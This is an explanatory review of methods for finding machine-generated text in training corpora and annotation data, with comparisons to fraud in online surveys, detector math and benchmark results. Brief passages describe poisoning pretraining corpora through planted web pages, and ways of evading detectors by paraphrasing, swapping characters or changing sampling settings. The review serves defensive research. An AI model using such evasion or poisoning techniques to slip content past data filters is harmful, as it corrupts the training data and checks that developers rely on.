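# Detecting machine-generated text in training corpora, with lessons from online survey fraud

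## How model outputs enter training data, and how detection is scored

A language model is a program that learns to predict text. Developers build one in two broad stages. They first train it on a pretraining corpus, a very large body of text mostly from the web, and then adjust it with feedback data, the ratings, comparisons, labels and written answers that people supply. Until recently, developers could mostly assume that people had produced both kinds of material. Since chatbots came into wide use at the end of 2022, people have published model-written pages, polished their own prose with models and used chatbots to do paid annotation work, and little of this output is marked as machine-generated. A developer who wants to remove it needs a detector, a program that scores how likely a text is to have come from a language model, or some other evidence of origin.

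Researchers who run online surveys have had a similar problem for longer. They pay strangers for answers, and some respondents cheat or turn out to be programs. Their experience shows what happens to a detection method after people have had time, and a reason, to defeat it.

### From web page to corpus

Few developers publish a full account of how they prepare their data. *Olmo 3* (2025) gives one for the Allen Institute for AI's open models, with document counts at most steps. The team started with 104 releases of Common Crawl, a public archive of repeated web crawls, running to the end of 2024. They extracted the readable text from each page's code, which gave them 252.6 billion documents. They then used simple rules to remove spam and adult sites, pages that were too short or too long, pages full of symbols or repetition, and pages with no English. That left 38.8 billion documents. Next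 they deduplicated the pool, which left 12.8 billion documents after they removed exact copies and 9.8 billion after they removed near-copies. Finally, they cut repeated passages, such as headers and footers, which left 9.7 billion.

The team then ran a quality classifier, a small program that scores each page by its resemblance to examples of good text, and gave high-scoring pages more weight in the final mix. That mix came to 5.93 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), 76% from web pages and 14% from academic PDFs. Other well-known corpora are built in much the same way. According to the comparison in *CORTEX* (2026), the pipelines for FineWeb, DCLM, C4 and Nemotron-CC all remove duplicates, and all except C4's isolate the main body of the page.

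No step in this outline removes a page because a model wrote it, and the quality stage may even favour such pages. For Olmo 3, the examples of good text included OpenHermes-2.5, UltraChat and WildChat, much of which chatbots wrote. This gives reason to expect a preference for model prose, but does not measure it. *Olmo 3* calls its mix "natural" data, but the crawl extends two years past the release of ChatGPT, so "natural" does not necessarily mean human-written.

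### Where feedback data come from

In the most common feedback task, an annotator sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. Developers train a reward model on these choices, as *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) explains, and then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Problems with these choices can therefore affect the model's answers to prompts well beyond those the annotators saw.

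For the *Community Alignment* dataset, described in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), a labelling vendor hired 3,603 annotators in five countries at $28 to $90 an hour. Annotators were instructed to give their own opinions rather than apply an external rubric. Commercial developers buy similar work. The Claude 4 system card, quoted in Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, lists data-labelling services and paid contractors among the sources of training data. Users also contribute data. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists chats and coding sessions from people who press a feedback button or otherwise allow the use. Outsiders can check very little of this. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on the method, notes that even when a developer publishes the behaviour it wants, nobody outside knows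 exactly how that translates into data collection.

### Four routes in, and one that does not count

The most obvious way for model outputs to enter training data is through generated web pages. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* that about 24% of crawlable pages in August 2026 contained text that a model had generated or edited.

Model output also enters training data when people write a page themselves and have a chatbot revise it. Nakajima and Mizuno (2026), in *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, cite an estimate that models had modified the text of at least 13.5% of biomedical abstracts in 2024, and developers prize academic text. Whether such text should count as machine-generated depends on the purpose, and a developer cleaning a corpus may well not care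 about a corrected comma. *'Your AI Text is not Mine'* (2026) argues that a search for any model involvement must above all avoid flagging text written without a model, while a search for mostly model-written text should aim for good overall discrimination.

Annotators add model output to training data when they use a chatbot to do their tasks. They paste the task into the chatbot and submit its reply, or let it choose between two answers, and the developer pays a human wage for a model's judgement. If the task asks for a choice or a rating, the response is bounded and contains no prose for a text detector to examine.

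Finally, some people plant text on purpose. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) found that outsiders could get material into pretraining corpora through ordinary web pages they do not own. How much gets through depends heavily on the pipeline. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) followed text from Poison Fountain, a source of deliberately spoiled training text, through three standard pipelines and found that 0.1% survived DCLM's, 13.0% survived FineWeb's and 50.8% survived C4's.

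Developers often generate training text deliberately, for instance by having a model rephrase web pages as tutorials, one of the recipes in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026). They know which model wrote this synthetic data, from what prompt and in what quantity, and they can remove it. European law requires developers to publish a summary of their training content that covers scraped data, user data and synthetic data as distinct sources, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The synthetic heading in the Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) is for data that AI models generated for training purposes. If a crawler collected a page that someone else had generated with a chatbot, the page would count as scraped data, so the summaries don't show how much unlabelled model text a corpus holds.

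### The comparison with online surveys

A researcher who runs an online survey pays for human answers, usually through a company that keeps a panel of registered participants. The researcher cannot see who is answering and has to judge from the traces respondents leave. A developer who buys comparisons through a labelling vendor is in nearly the same position. The parallel with web text is looser, because nobody paid web authors specifically for human writing.

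One of the two broad kinds of defence that survey researchers rely on is the attention check, a question with a known right answer. *The Race between Agentic AI Capabilities and Data Quality Control* (Panda, Chona and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a question that requires careful reading. A typical example tells participants to tick "strongly disagree" whatever they think. For annotation, *Users as Annotators* (2025) lists similar known-answer tasks among the standard quality controls, along with agreement between annotators. But it points out that a preference often has no right answer to check against.

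Response fingerprinting is based on how an answer was submitted, not whether it is right. It uses the device, network address, timing and keystrokes, and whether the same pattern of answers appears under several names. It can also detect programs, at least for now. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) reports that AI agents, programs that can operate a web browser, left distinctive input patterns when they filled in test surveys.

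"AI in surveys" can mean several things, and evidence about one of them often gets used for another. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, separate three:

- An AI-assisted response comes from a real participant who used a chatbot for some or all of an answer.
- An automated respondent may simply receive a survey link from its owner and complete that one survey.
- A more capable automated respondent would keep up a panel account by itself, taking survey after survey with no person involved.

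Panda and colleagues observe that a person who uses a model for assistance can still reject a bad answer before submitting it. An automated respondent removes that human check. *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* (2026) also distinguishes between revising a participant's own answer and generating the whole answer, which is similar to the distinction between edited and generated web pages.

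Rothschild and colleagues wrote a reply to the political scientist Sean Westwood, who had warned that language models could threaten online survey research as a whole. They object that passing a quality check after being given a link does not show that a program could survive on a platform such as Prolific or CloudResearch, where the operator keeps identity records, behaviour histories and device data. One of the five authors works for Prolific and another used to advise it, and the journal they sent the reply to rejected it. Their distinction still seems right, but it does not establish that the platforms actually catch such programs.

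### Scoring a detector

A detector's sensitivity is the share of machine-generated texts that it flags. Its false-positive rate is the share of human-written texts that it flags by mistake. Prevalence is the true share of items in a collection that a model generated or edited.

The table below applies error rates measured by Visokay and colleagues to a hypothetical collection of 10,000 English pages, 2,000 of them machine-generated. They found that an open detector from the company Pangram had a sensitivity of 72% on a benchmark of generated English text and a false-positive rate of 4.5% on English-only pages from before 2022, when the web held hardly any model output.

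| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-generated | 1,440 | 560 | 2,000 |
| Human | 360 | 7,640 | 8,000 |
| All pages | 1,800 | 8,200 | 10,000 |

Of the 1,800 flags, 1,440 are right, or 80%. For prevalence $p$, sensitivity $s$ and false-positive rate $f$, the share of flags that are right is

$$\frac{ps}{ps + (1-p)f}.$$

Prevalence therefore matters as much as the quality of the detector. If only 200 of the 10,000 pages were machine-generated, the same detector would flag 144 of them along with 441 human pages, so about three in four flags would be wrong. In *Who Wrote This?*, Schnell (2026) gives the example of a better detector, with 95% sensitivity and a 5% false-positive rate. Its flags are right 95% of the time when half the texts are machine-generated, but only about 16% of the time when 1% are.

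A detector's error rates change when it moves from a benchmark to the web. Visokay and colleagues set their threshold to give 1% false positives on human-written benchmark text. The rate rose to the 4.5% in the table on real web pages from before 2022, and to 28.5% on pages mixing English with another language, possibly because the detector was reacting to site templates. If the table used 28.5% with its other figures unchanged, only 39% of flags would be correct.

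The harm from false flags depends on how the flags are used. A developer who deleted all 1,800 flagged pages would cut the machine-generated share from 20% to about 7% but would also lose 360 human pages. That loss may be acceptable in a corpus of billions of pages, unless it falls mainly on one kind of writer. Refusing to pay 360 honest workers would be harder to justify. An auditor who only wants to know the prevalence has the easiest task, because they can correct the total number of flags for known error rates without judging individual pages.

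Many papers also report AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that a randomly chosen machine-generated text gets a higher score than a randomly chosen human one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. *ARB* (2026), a benchmark for detectors, warns that a detector with a respectable AUROC can still catch almost no machine-generated text at a low false-positive rate. As an extreme example, suppose 2% of human texts score above every machine-generated text and the other 98% score below every one. The AUROC is 0.98, but any threshold strict enough to flag only 1% of human texts catches no machine-generated text.

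### Two kinds of adaptation

Detectors also become less accurate over time, sometimes without anyone intending it. A company releases a new model whose style differs from the last one's, and a detector trained on the old style stops working. *Simplex-Optimized Hybrid Ensemble for Large Language Model Text Detection* (2025) calls this generative distribution drift. Nakajima and Mizuno measured it by having 23 model versions rewrite 4,000 scientific abstracts and training detectors only on each vendor's earlier versions. With false positives held at 1%, the detectors caught more than 99% of rewrites just before the sharpest break between generations and 3.8% just after it. Such breaks were rare, and detection stayed above 85% for 18 of the 20 versions that had predecessors. Human writing also changes. In *Hitting a Moving Target* (2026), conventionally trained detectors mistook increasing amounts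 of human text for model output as the date of the text advanced from 2010 to 2020.

The other kind of adaptation comes from people, such as survey participants and annotators, who lose money if they fail a check and so have reason to find out what gave them away and change it. Retraining is a reasonable answer to drift, since detectors trained on a new version's rewrites caught nearly all of them in Nakajima and Mizuno's tests. It may help only briefly against paid evasion, because people then adapt to the new check. Most people who write web pages have probably never thought about a corpus filter, so drift is likely to be the main problem in pretraining data. Feedback data are subject to both drift and paid evasion, and the survey record is the closer guide for them.

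Three questions therefore need evidence. Can anyone find unlabelled model output at the error rates and prevalences of real collections, as opposed to benchmarks? Does removing that output give developers better models than leaving it in, given that they also lose some human text? And how long does a detection method keep working, first as models change and then once people are paid to evade it?

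## What theory says about telling model text from human text

There is a limit on how well any detector can separate human text from model text, and it depends on how much the two overlap. The usual measure is the total variation distance, or TV. Take any collection of possible texts, $E$, and compare the chance that a human text falls in it with the chance that a model text does. TV is the largest difference that any choice of $E$ can give. In the notation of a survey of the field, *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023),

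$$\mathrm{TV}(H,M)=\max_E\,\lvert P_H(E)-P_M(E)\rvert .$$

TV is 0 when people and the model produce every text with the same probability, and 1 when they never produce the same text.

For a detector with a fixed threshold, $E$ is the set of texts it flags, so its sensitivity can exceed its false-positive rate by at most TV. If TV is 0.2, a detector that flags 1% of human texts can catch at most 21% of model texts. TV changes with the model, the prompts, the genre and the human writers in the comparison.

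### The ceiling for a single text

Sadasivan and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text Be Reliably Detected?*, turned this into a bound on AUROC:

$$\mathrm{AUROC}\le \tfrac12+\mathrm{TV}-\tfrac{\mathrm{TV}^2}{2}.$$

The bound follows from the curve of a detector's sensitivity against its false-positive rate $f$ as the threshold loosens. AUROC is the area under this curve. The curve lies inside a square with sides of length 1 and cannot rise above $f+\mathrm{TV}$, so the area under it excludes a triangle in the square's top left corner. Two sides of the triangle have length $1-\mathrm{TV}$, so its area is $(1-\mathrm{TV})^2/2$. Subtracting that from 1, the area of the square, gives the bound.

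For TV = 0.5 the ceiling is 0.875, and for TV = 0.2 it is 0.68. *Uncertainty in Authorship* (2025) expresses the same limit as an error rate. When half the texts are machine-generated, even the best detector misclassifies a fraction $\frac12(1-\mathrm{TV})$ of all texts, which is 25% for TV = 0.5 and 40% for TV = 0.2.

The best detector often falls short of the AUROC ceiling. For a given TV, its AUROC can be as low as $(1+\mathrm{TV})/2$, or 0.6 when TV is 0.2. But a detector with a low AUROC can still be useful for cleaning a corpus. Suppose that a fifth of a model's output contains phrases no person would write, and the rest has the same distribution as human text. TV is then 0.2 and the best AUROC is 0.6, but a developer could delete that fifth without losing any human pages.

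### Many texts from one source

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, accept the bound but object to applying it to one text at a time. For example, an investigator who suspects that a Twitter account is a bot can judge many of its posts together. They prove that if the posts are independent, and either all human or all from the model, the TV between the two possible collections approaches 1 as the number of posts grows. This holds for any nonzero TV for a single post, however small.

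The proof relies on counting. Suppose 40% of human pages and 60% of a model's pages have a feature, such as a closing summary, so that the difference $\delta$ is 0.2. An auditor flags a website if more than half of the sampled pages have the feature. The binomial distribution gives the following error rates.

| Independent pages sampled | Model sites flagged | Human sites flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
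| 9 | 73% | 27% |
| 25 | 85% | 15% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% |
| 201 | 99.8% | 0.2% |

For $n$ texts, TV is guaranteed to be at least $1-2e^{-n\delta^2/2}$. The number of texts needed therefore grows with $1/\delta^2$, so halving the difference $\delta$ means collecting four times as many. For an AUROC of 0.99 at $\delta=0.2$, the formula of Chakraborty and colleagues gives 133 texts, but their derivation assumes that the best detector always reaches the AUROC ceiling. With the lower figure of $(1+\mathrm{TV})/2$ instead, the guarantee takes 231 texts, and the number still grows with $1/\delta^2$.

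Chakraborty and colleagues also tested the idea on news articles and Wikipedia paragraphs. When they gave a simple word-count classifier two passages from the same source instead of one, its AUROC rose from 0.73 to 0.97. This jump is surprisingly large, because the second passage would raise the AUROC only to about 0.81 if both passages carried equal, independent and normally distributed evidence. The experiment supports the theorem's prediction that more text makes detection easier, but something else probably contributed to the size of the effect.

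A single short page in a corpus may therefore be impossible to classify even when the website it came from can be classified. A pipeline that scores each page separately loses the evidence from the site's other pages. Evidence also accumulates across an annotator's texts, and *Online Detection of LLM-Generated Texts via Sequential Hypothesis Testing by Betting* (2024) describes how a developer can check them as they arrive. A program starts with a notional stake and bets, text by text, that the source is a model. If the source is human, the stake has at most a 5% chance of ever growing twentyfold, so an auditor who waits until then to raise the alarm keeps false alarms to 5%, however often they check.

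The many-sample theorem doesn't require the samples to be prose. An annotator's choices between two answers could also reveal a chatbot, if the chatbot chooses differently from people. Each choice would probably provide little evidence. With a $\delta$ of 0.05 instead of 0.2, the auditor would need 16 times as many samples.

### When pages do not add up

Pages on one website are rarely independent. They may share a template, a topic or a prompt, and 200 near-copies of a page provide little more evidence than one copy. Survey statisticians have a standard correction for clustered samples like these. If 200 pages come in batches of 20, and pages in the same batch have a correlation of 0.5, they provide about as much evidence as 19 independent pages. In the example above, detection would fall from nearly perfect to a sensitivity of about 81% and a false-positive rate of about 19%.

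Chakraborty and colleagues extend their theorem to dependent samples, but detection then requires more samples. They measure dependence with a number $\rho$, which is 0 for independent samples and 1 when the earlier samples fully determine what to expect of the next. Their proof works only if the dependence is weak compared with $\delta$. For pages in groups of ten and $\delta=0.2$, $\rho$ has to be below about 0.11. Detection may still be possible above that value, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

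Grouping pages by source works best for sites that a model wrote entirely, and worst for those where people occasionally paste in a chatbot's paragraph. If a model wrote only a share $q$ of a site's pages, the difference between a random page from that site and a random human page shrinks from $\delta$ to $q\delta$. At $q=0.1$, an auditor needs about 100 times as many pages to detect the model's text as for a site it wrote entirely, and still doesn't know which pages to remove.

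Variation among human writers is a more serious problem, at least when a flag has consequences for a person. The 40% in the example is an average over all writers. Someone who ends 60% of their pages with a summary looks the same as the model on this test, and with 201 pages the auditor would flag that person 99.8% of the time. Collecting more text reduces chance errors but makes it more likely that such a person is wrongly flagged.

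In *Robust Detection of LLM-Generated Text under Contamination*, Li, Chakraborty and Tewari (2026) treat human writing as a set of possible writers, so a detector has to tell the model apart from every one of them. They also allow for editing, which leads them to revise the many-sample result. The model chooses each token with probability $1-\epsilon$, and an editor, who can see all the preceding text and follow any rule, chooses it with probability $\epsilon$.

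Whether the editor can hide the model depends on how strongly the model overuses its favourite tokens. For each human writer, find the token and context where the ratio of the model's probability to the writer's is highest. Then take the writer for whom this highest ratio is smallest, and call its logarithm $D_0$. Li and colleagues prove that the boundary lies at

$$\epsilon = 1-e^{-D_0}.$$

If an editor replaces a large enough share of a model's tokens, no test can tell the result from human text, however long it is. Below that share, some tests have error rates that approach zero as the text gets longer. The share depends on how much more probability the model gives any token than the closest human writer does. If the model never gives a token more than twice the writer's probability, replacing half the tokens is enough to hide it. If the highest ratio is 1.25, replacing a fifth is enough.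 The editor adds the tokens that the model underuses, so that every token is as probable in the edited text as in the writer's.

So a difference between the original distributions is no longer enough for detection. The boundary is exact only under the assumptions of Li and colleagues, including that each token depends on a fixed number of preceding tokens. The boundary also depends on the single most overused token. In principle, a model that greatly overuses one token in one rare context stays detectable under heavy editing, but the text might have to be extremely long for the overuse to show up often enough.

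### Does training close the gap?

The limits on detection matter most if the total variation distance (TV) between model text and human text is small. *Uncertainty in Authorship* argues that TV will become small because developers train models to match human text, and that detection can therefore work only for a time.

Developers pretrain a model by adjusting it to reduce its next-token loss, a penalty for giving low probability to the token that actually came next. Cao and Vempala (2025), in *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction*, prove that this also makes longer passages realistic. If a test could tell $k$ tokens of model output from the $k$ tokens that followed the same opening in the original text, a developer could lower the loss by using the test to make the ​passages it identifies as model output less likely. So if a model's loss is already about as low as its size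 allows, no test up to a given size can tell the two apart.

This is weaker than a total variation distance of zero, because the theorem covers only passages of $k$ tokens and tests of limited size, and it allows a small remaining advantage that might add up over a long document. Cao and Vempala prove it for recurrent networks, an older design than the transformers behind most chatbots, and they assume that training finds the minimum.

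After pretraining, models are trained on feedback data to give helpful answers, not to imitate human text. In *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs*, Anand, Singh and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of this later training by comparing base models, which have had only pretraining, with post-trained versions of the same models. Both continued the same human-written openings from news, fiction, essays, opinion pieces and scientific abstracts, and the researchers kept only continuations within 20% of the human one's length. Pangram's detector flagged 98.5% of the post-trained outputs and 9.2% of the base outputs. GPTZero, another commercial detector, flagged 84.5% and 2.9%, respectively.

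Apart from sampling error, the difference between two flag rates cannot exceed TV. The Pangram figures therefore imply a TV of at least 0.89 between base and post-trained outputs, where 1 means no overlap. Anand and colleagues also found that, in all five kinds of writing, the word sequences shared with a large collection of pre-2023 text were shorter for post-trained outputs than for base outputs. *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on the Quality and Detectability* (2025) suggests some likely reasons. After training on human feedback, a small Llama model gave longer, more repetitive answers, which detectors caught more easily.

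A low flag rate for base-model text may mean that the detector relies on the wrong features, so it doesn't show that the TV between base-model and human text is small. Commercial detectors are presumably designed to detect chatbot text, and Anand and colleagues screened out the base models' degenerate outputs. *Diversity Boosts AI-Generated Text Detection* (2025) reports on a detector whose training set included base-model text. In a study of only 600 texts, that detector classified base outputs with 97.33% accuracy and outputs from some of the post-trained variants with 100% accuracy.

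On this evidence, training models to imitate human text brings their output closer to it, but the training that turns them into chatbots moves it away again. Chatbots probably produce most of the unlabelled model text on the web, so the total variation distance (TV) that matters for a corpus doesn't seem to be approaching zero. That could change if developers started to reward prose that reads like a person's.

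### The best possible detector and the real ones

These limits describe a detector that knows exactly how likely every text is under both distributions. No such detector exists, because nobody has the probabilities for human writing, and outsiders don't have them for most commercial models. A high TV therefore means only that a good detector could exist. The test in Li and colleagues' proof requires knowledge of the human writers and the editing rate, which they acknowledge is generally unavailable.

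An ideal detector can ignore unhelpful words, but many real ones average over every word, so more text can make them worse. In *When Less is More*, Han, Xu and Cai (2026) removed the half of each text whose tokens were easiest to predict and scored the rest with GPT-2-XL, an old open model. For text from five older or smaller models, the average AUROC rose from 0.85 to 0.93. For text from GPT-4-Turbo, it fell from 0.82 to 0.79, so a developer cannot assume the same cut will help with every model's text.

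Some tokens in a text also provide more evidence than others of whether a model wrote it. *On the Salience of Low-Probability Tokens for AI-Generated Text Detection* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared human news articles with continuations by a Llama model, ranking each token among a scoring model's predictions. The difference in rank between human and model text was about 3.5 times as large at the 15% of positions where the token was least expected as at high-probability positions. A 100-token page has about 15 such positions, and a page of stock phrases may contain very little evidence.

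The theorems also don't address how hard it is to evade detection. They assume the two distributions are fixed, but someone who rewrites a chatbot's answer, or asks it for a different style, changes one of them. A watermark changes it in the other direction, deliberately increasing $\delta$. The boundary that Li and colleagues found shows how much of a text an ideal editor must replace, but not how much work that takes or whether a simple tool could do it. In the experiments of Chakraborty and colleagues, an off-the-shelf paraphrasing program reduced detection performance by about 15%, although the detector still did better on longer texts.

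## Laboratory tests of text detectors

Nobody has the exact probabilities an ideal detector would need, so real detectors use one of two substitutes. A zero-shot detector takes its probabilities from an existing language model and needs no training examples. A supervised detector is a classifier trained on large numbers of human-written and machine-generated texts. The best of both kinds do well on ordinary chatbot prose in English, but the two kinds fail for different reasons.

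### Detectors that use a model's probabilities

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The perplexity of a text measures how improbable the model finds its tokens on average. Chatbots tend to choose probable tokens, so the simplest zero-shot detector flags any text with low perplexity.

But perplexity also depends on the subject. *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars* (Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a chatbot asked for a few sentences about a capybara that is an astrophysicist. The answer contains such unlikely combinations of words that it has a high perplexity for any model that isn't given the request, so the simple detector classifies it as human writing. Other text, such as "4, 5, 6" after "1, 2, 3", is predictable whether a person or a model wrote it.

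*DetectGPT* (2023) introduced a detector that compares a text with altered copies of itself. One model makes the copies by changing the text slightly, and a second model measures how much less probable they are than the original. Machine-generated text tends to lie near a local peak of the model's probabilities, so most small changes make it less probable. Human text shows this pattern less. For several generators, the method raised AUROC on news articles by more than 0.1 over the best earlier zero-shot detector. It is slow because the second model has to score every copy.

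*Fast-DetectGPT* (2023) replaced the altered copies with a calculation at each token. Given the preceding text, the detector computes how surprising the next token would be on average if the model chose it, then compares that with how surprising the actual token is.

Binoculars, the detector that Hans and colleagues built, divides the actual surprise by the expected surprise, and it uses two closely related models:

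$$B=\frac{-\sum_i \log q(x_i)}{-\sum_i\sum_v p(v)\log q(v)}.$$

Here $x_i$ is the actual token at position $i$, and $v$ runs over every token that could have appeared there. The probabilities $p$ come from Falcon-7B, an open model, and $q$ from a version of it tuned to follow instructions. Averaged over the text, the top line is the logarithm of the perplexity. The bottom line gives the cross-perplexity, which is the surprise expected if Falcon-7B had chosen the tokens.

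Suppose a text begins "The capybara gazed at the", and both models give "stars" a probability of 50%, "moon" 25% and "river" 25%. The expected surprise is 1.04. If the next word is "stars", its surprise is 0.69, and the ratio of actual to expected surprise is 0.67. If it is "river", the surprise is 1.39 and the ratio is 1.33. A writer who chose words as often as the models predict would average 1 over a long text. Chatbots choose likely words more often than that, so their ratio is lower. The real capybara passage, which GPT-4 wrote, had an average surprise of 2.20, well above the means for human and machine text. But its Binoculars score was 0.73, which implies an expected surprise of about 3.0. Binoculars flags texts that score below 0.901, so it correctly classified the passage as machine-generated.

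In tests on news, creative writing and student essays, Hans and colleagues' detector, Binoculars, caught more than 90% of ChatGPT's texts at a false-positive rate of 0.01%, without training on any ChatGPT output. Asking a Llama model to write like a pirate lowered sensitivity by only 1%. However, Binoculars flagged three of the 11 famous texts tested as machine-generated, because models have memorised such texts and they therefore have low perplexity. The US Constitution, for example, scored 0.76. The researchers note that this may be undesirable when cleaning training corpora. Random strings of tokens scored about 1.35, high enough to pass as human writing, so a developer would need another filter to remove machine-made gibberish.

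A detector's accuracy also depends on its scoring model. Han and colleagues (see the previous section) generated text with five small open models. When the generator also did the scoring, the average AUROC was 0.99 for Fast-DetectGPT and 0.93 for DetectGPT. With GPT-2-XL as the scoring model, these averages fell to 0.85 and 0.72. Someone who audits web pages seldom knows which model wrote them, so the lower figures are the relevant ones. The same detector can also be run with different scoring models. *SPADE* (2026) runs both Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT with pairs of Falcon, Llama and Qwen models, and results for one pair may not hold for another.

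### Detectors trained on examples

Pangram is a commercial supervised detector. *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier* (Emi and Spero, 2024) describes how the company trained an early version. The company started with about 28 million human documents from 2021 or earlier, before chatbots were in wide use, and had language models write "mirrors" of some of these documents, matching each one's topic and length. For a restaurant review, the prompt might give the star rating, business name and word count, according to *DAMAGE* (2025). With such pairs, the classifier cannot rely on differences in subject or length.

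After the first few pairs, most are too easy to teach the classifier much, and generating mirrors for all 28 million documents would cost too much. Emi and Spero therefore ran a partly trained classifier over the human documents, added the false positives and new mirrors to the training set, and trained again. This concentrates the training on human writing that resembles a chatbot's, which should reduce false positives in particular.

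Pangram was 99% accurate on its developer's own benchmark of 1,976 documents. An experiment with email is more informative because it tests the classifier on a kind of writing it was not trained on. When Emi and Spero left all email out of training, Pangram wrongly flagged 0.8% of the emails of Enron, a company whose messages became public after its collapse, and missed about 2% of generated emails. After training on most of the Enron emails, it made no errors on 1,000 that they had held back. The unfamiliar genre therefore increased errors only slightly. Web pages can be far less familiar than email, and Visokay and colleagues measured false-positive rates several times higher for an open Pangram detector on real pages.

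Pangram also publishes open models called EditLens, which score how much a language model has edited a text. According to *MixDetect* (2026), their dataset contains human texts, versions that models edited and versions that models wrote entirely. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026) treats scores below 0.16 as human, scores from 0.16 to 0.63 as edited and higher scores as machine-generated. It also reports that "notably" was 27 times as frequent in model-edited text as in human text, and "consequently" 21 times, differences that EditLens could use as evidence. A developer could set the threshold to keep corrected pages and remove rewritten ones.

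*SnapJudge* (2026), which introduces a rival detector, compares EditLens with zero-shot methods on human-written texts that models had polished to different degrees. The table gives the percentage of texts that each detector caught.

| Polishing | EditLens, Llama version | EditLens, RoBERTa version | Fast-DetectGPT | Binoculars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely minor | 7.8 | 2.6 | 1.5 | 4.6 |
| Minor | 12.9 | 3.0 | 1.3 | 6.4 |
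| Major | 65.1 | 26.0 | 1.4 | 18.2 |

The larger EditLens model also beat SnapJudge itself, which caught 40.8% of the texts with major polishing, so the comparison is unlikely to be biased towards EditLens. Every detector in the table misses most lightly edited texts. That may not matter to a developer who is happy to keep such pages, but an auditor trying to count every page written or edited by a model would find too few.

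### Accuracy at a fixed false-positive rate

Developers usually test a detector on texts they generated themselves, which makes results hard to compare across detectors. Dugan, Hwang and colleagues (2024) built *RAID*, a shared benchmark of more than 6 million generated texts. They took about 2,000 human documents from each of eight domains: scientific abstracts, books, news, poetry, recipes, Reddit posts, film reviews and Wikipedia. For each document, they generated counterparts with 11 models and up to four ways of choosing tokens, then altered the texts in 11 ways meant to mislead detectors. They set each detector's threshold to give a 5% false positive rate on the human documents, so that no detector could score higher simply by flagging more text.

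The table shows the sensitivity, in percent, of five of the 12 detectors. GPTZero and Originality are commercial, and GLTR is an early zero-shot method. RADAR is a supervised detector that its developers trained against attempts to deceive it. The last three columns cover all 11 models.

| Detector | ChatGPT | GPT-4 | Mistral, base model | All 11 models | Paraphrased | Synonyms swapped | Characters swapped |
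|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Originality | 98.2 | 89.9 | 71.0 | 85.0 | 96.7 | 96.5 | 9.3 |
| Binoculars | 99.6 | 91.9 | 62.3 | 79.6 | 80.3 | 43.5 | 37.7 |
| RADAR | 82.1 | 76.0 | 54.1 | 70.9 | 67.3 | 67.5 | 59.3 |
| GPTZero | 99.4 | 97.1 | 28.9 | 66.5 | 64.0 | 61.0 | 66.2 |
| GLTR | 81.4 | 53.7 | 49.1 | 62.6 | 47.2 | 31.2 | 24.3 |

The low scores on base models agree with the finding of Anand and colleagues that detectors mostly miss text from models without chatbot training. Perplexity helps explain this. When Dugan and colleagues scored the texts with a Llama model, mean perplexity was 9.1 for human documents, 3.4 for ChatGPT's, and 14.0 for those from MPT, a base model. A detector that flags text with low perplexity would therefore tend to rank MPT's text as more human than the human documents.

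How a model chooses its tokens can matter even more. Dugan and colleagues found that a repetition penalty, a setting that makes a model less likely to reuse words, lowered detectors' accuracy by up to 38 percentage points. Among news texts, Binoculars detected every GPT-4 text when the model always chose its most probable token, but only 0.1% of Mistral texts generated with random sampling and a repetition penalty. Most people who use chatbot websites never see such settings, so this failure matters mainly for text from operators who run open models themselves.

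Supervised detectors had trouble with unfamiliar domains too. RADAR caught 99% of ChatGPT's book passages but only 0.4% of its film reviews. An older supervised detector trained only on GPT-2 text caught at least 95% of that model's output in five domains, but rarely more than 60% of the text from newer models. A developer needs to test a detector on the kinds of pages in the corpus, because a detector with a high overall detection rate can still miss almost all the machine-generated text in one domain.

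A false-positive rate of 5% is high for a collection where machine-generated text is rare. The false-positive rate of ZeroGPT, a commercial detector, was at least 16.9% at every threshold. When Dugan and colleagues lowered the permitted rate, sensitivity fell steeply for most detectors, with Binoculars the main exception.

### Length, web code, model and language

Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, compared four detectors (Binoculars, Pangram version 3, Desklib and DivEye) before using one to estimate how much new web text comes from models. Their five tests varied the text's length, whether it was inside a page's HTML, the company behind the model, the model's version and the language.

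| Test | Binoculars | Desklib | DivEye | Pangram v3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 words | Sensitivity 61.6%, false positives 35% | Human and model scores closer together but still separable | Limited separation | Human and model scores closer together but still separable |
| 11–50 words | Sensitivity 96.6%, false positives 17.9% | Better than at 1–10 words | Better, but less separation than the others | Better than at 1–10 words |
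| Over 50 words | Nearly perfect | Nearly perfect | Less separation than the others | Nearly perfect |
| Wrapped in HTML | Sensitivity fell from 100% to 88.6% | Slight shift, all scores above 0.9999 | Scores shifted completely | No change |
| GPT-4o, Claude, Gemini | Claude hardest, GPT-4o easiest | Slight difficulty with Gemini | Gemini hardest | Similar for all three |
| Five OpenAI models, from davinci-002 to GPT-4o | Consistent | Consistent | Conflicting descriptions | Missed the two oldest |
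| English, French, Japanese, Mandarin, Spanish | Failed on Japanese, needed different thresholds for the others | Clear separation only in English and Spanish | Clear separation only in English | Clear separation in all five |

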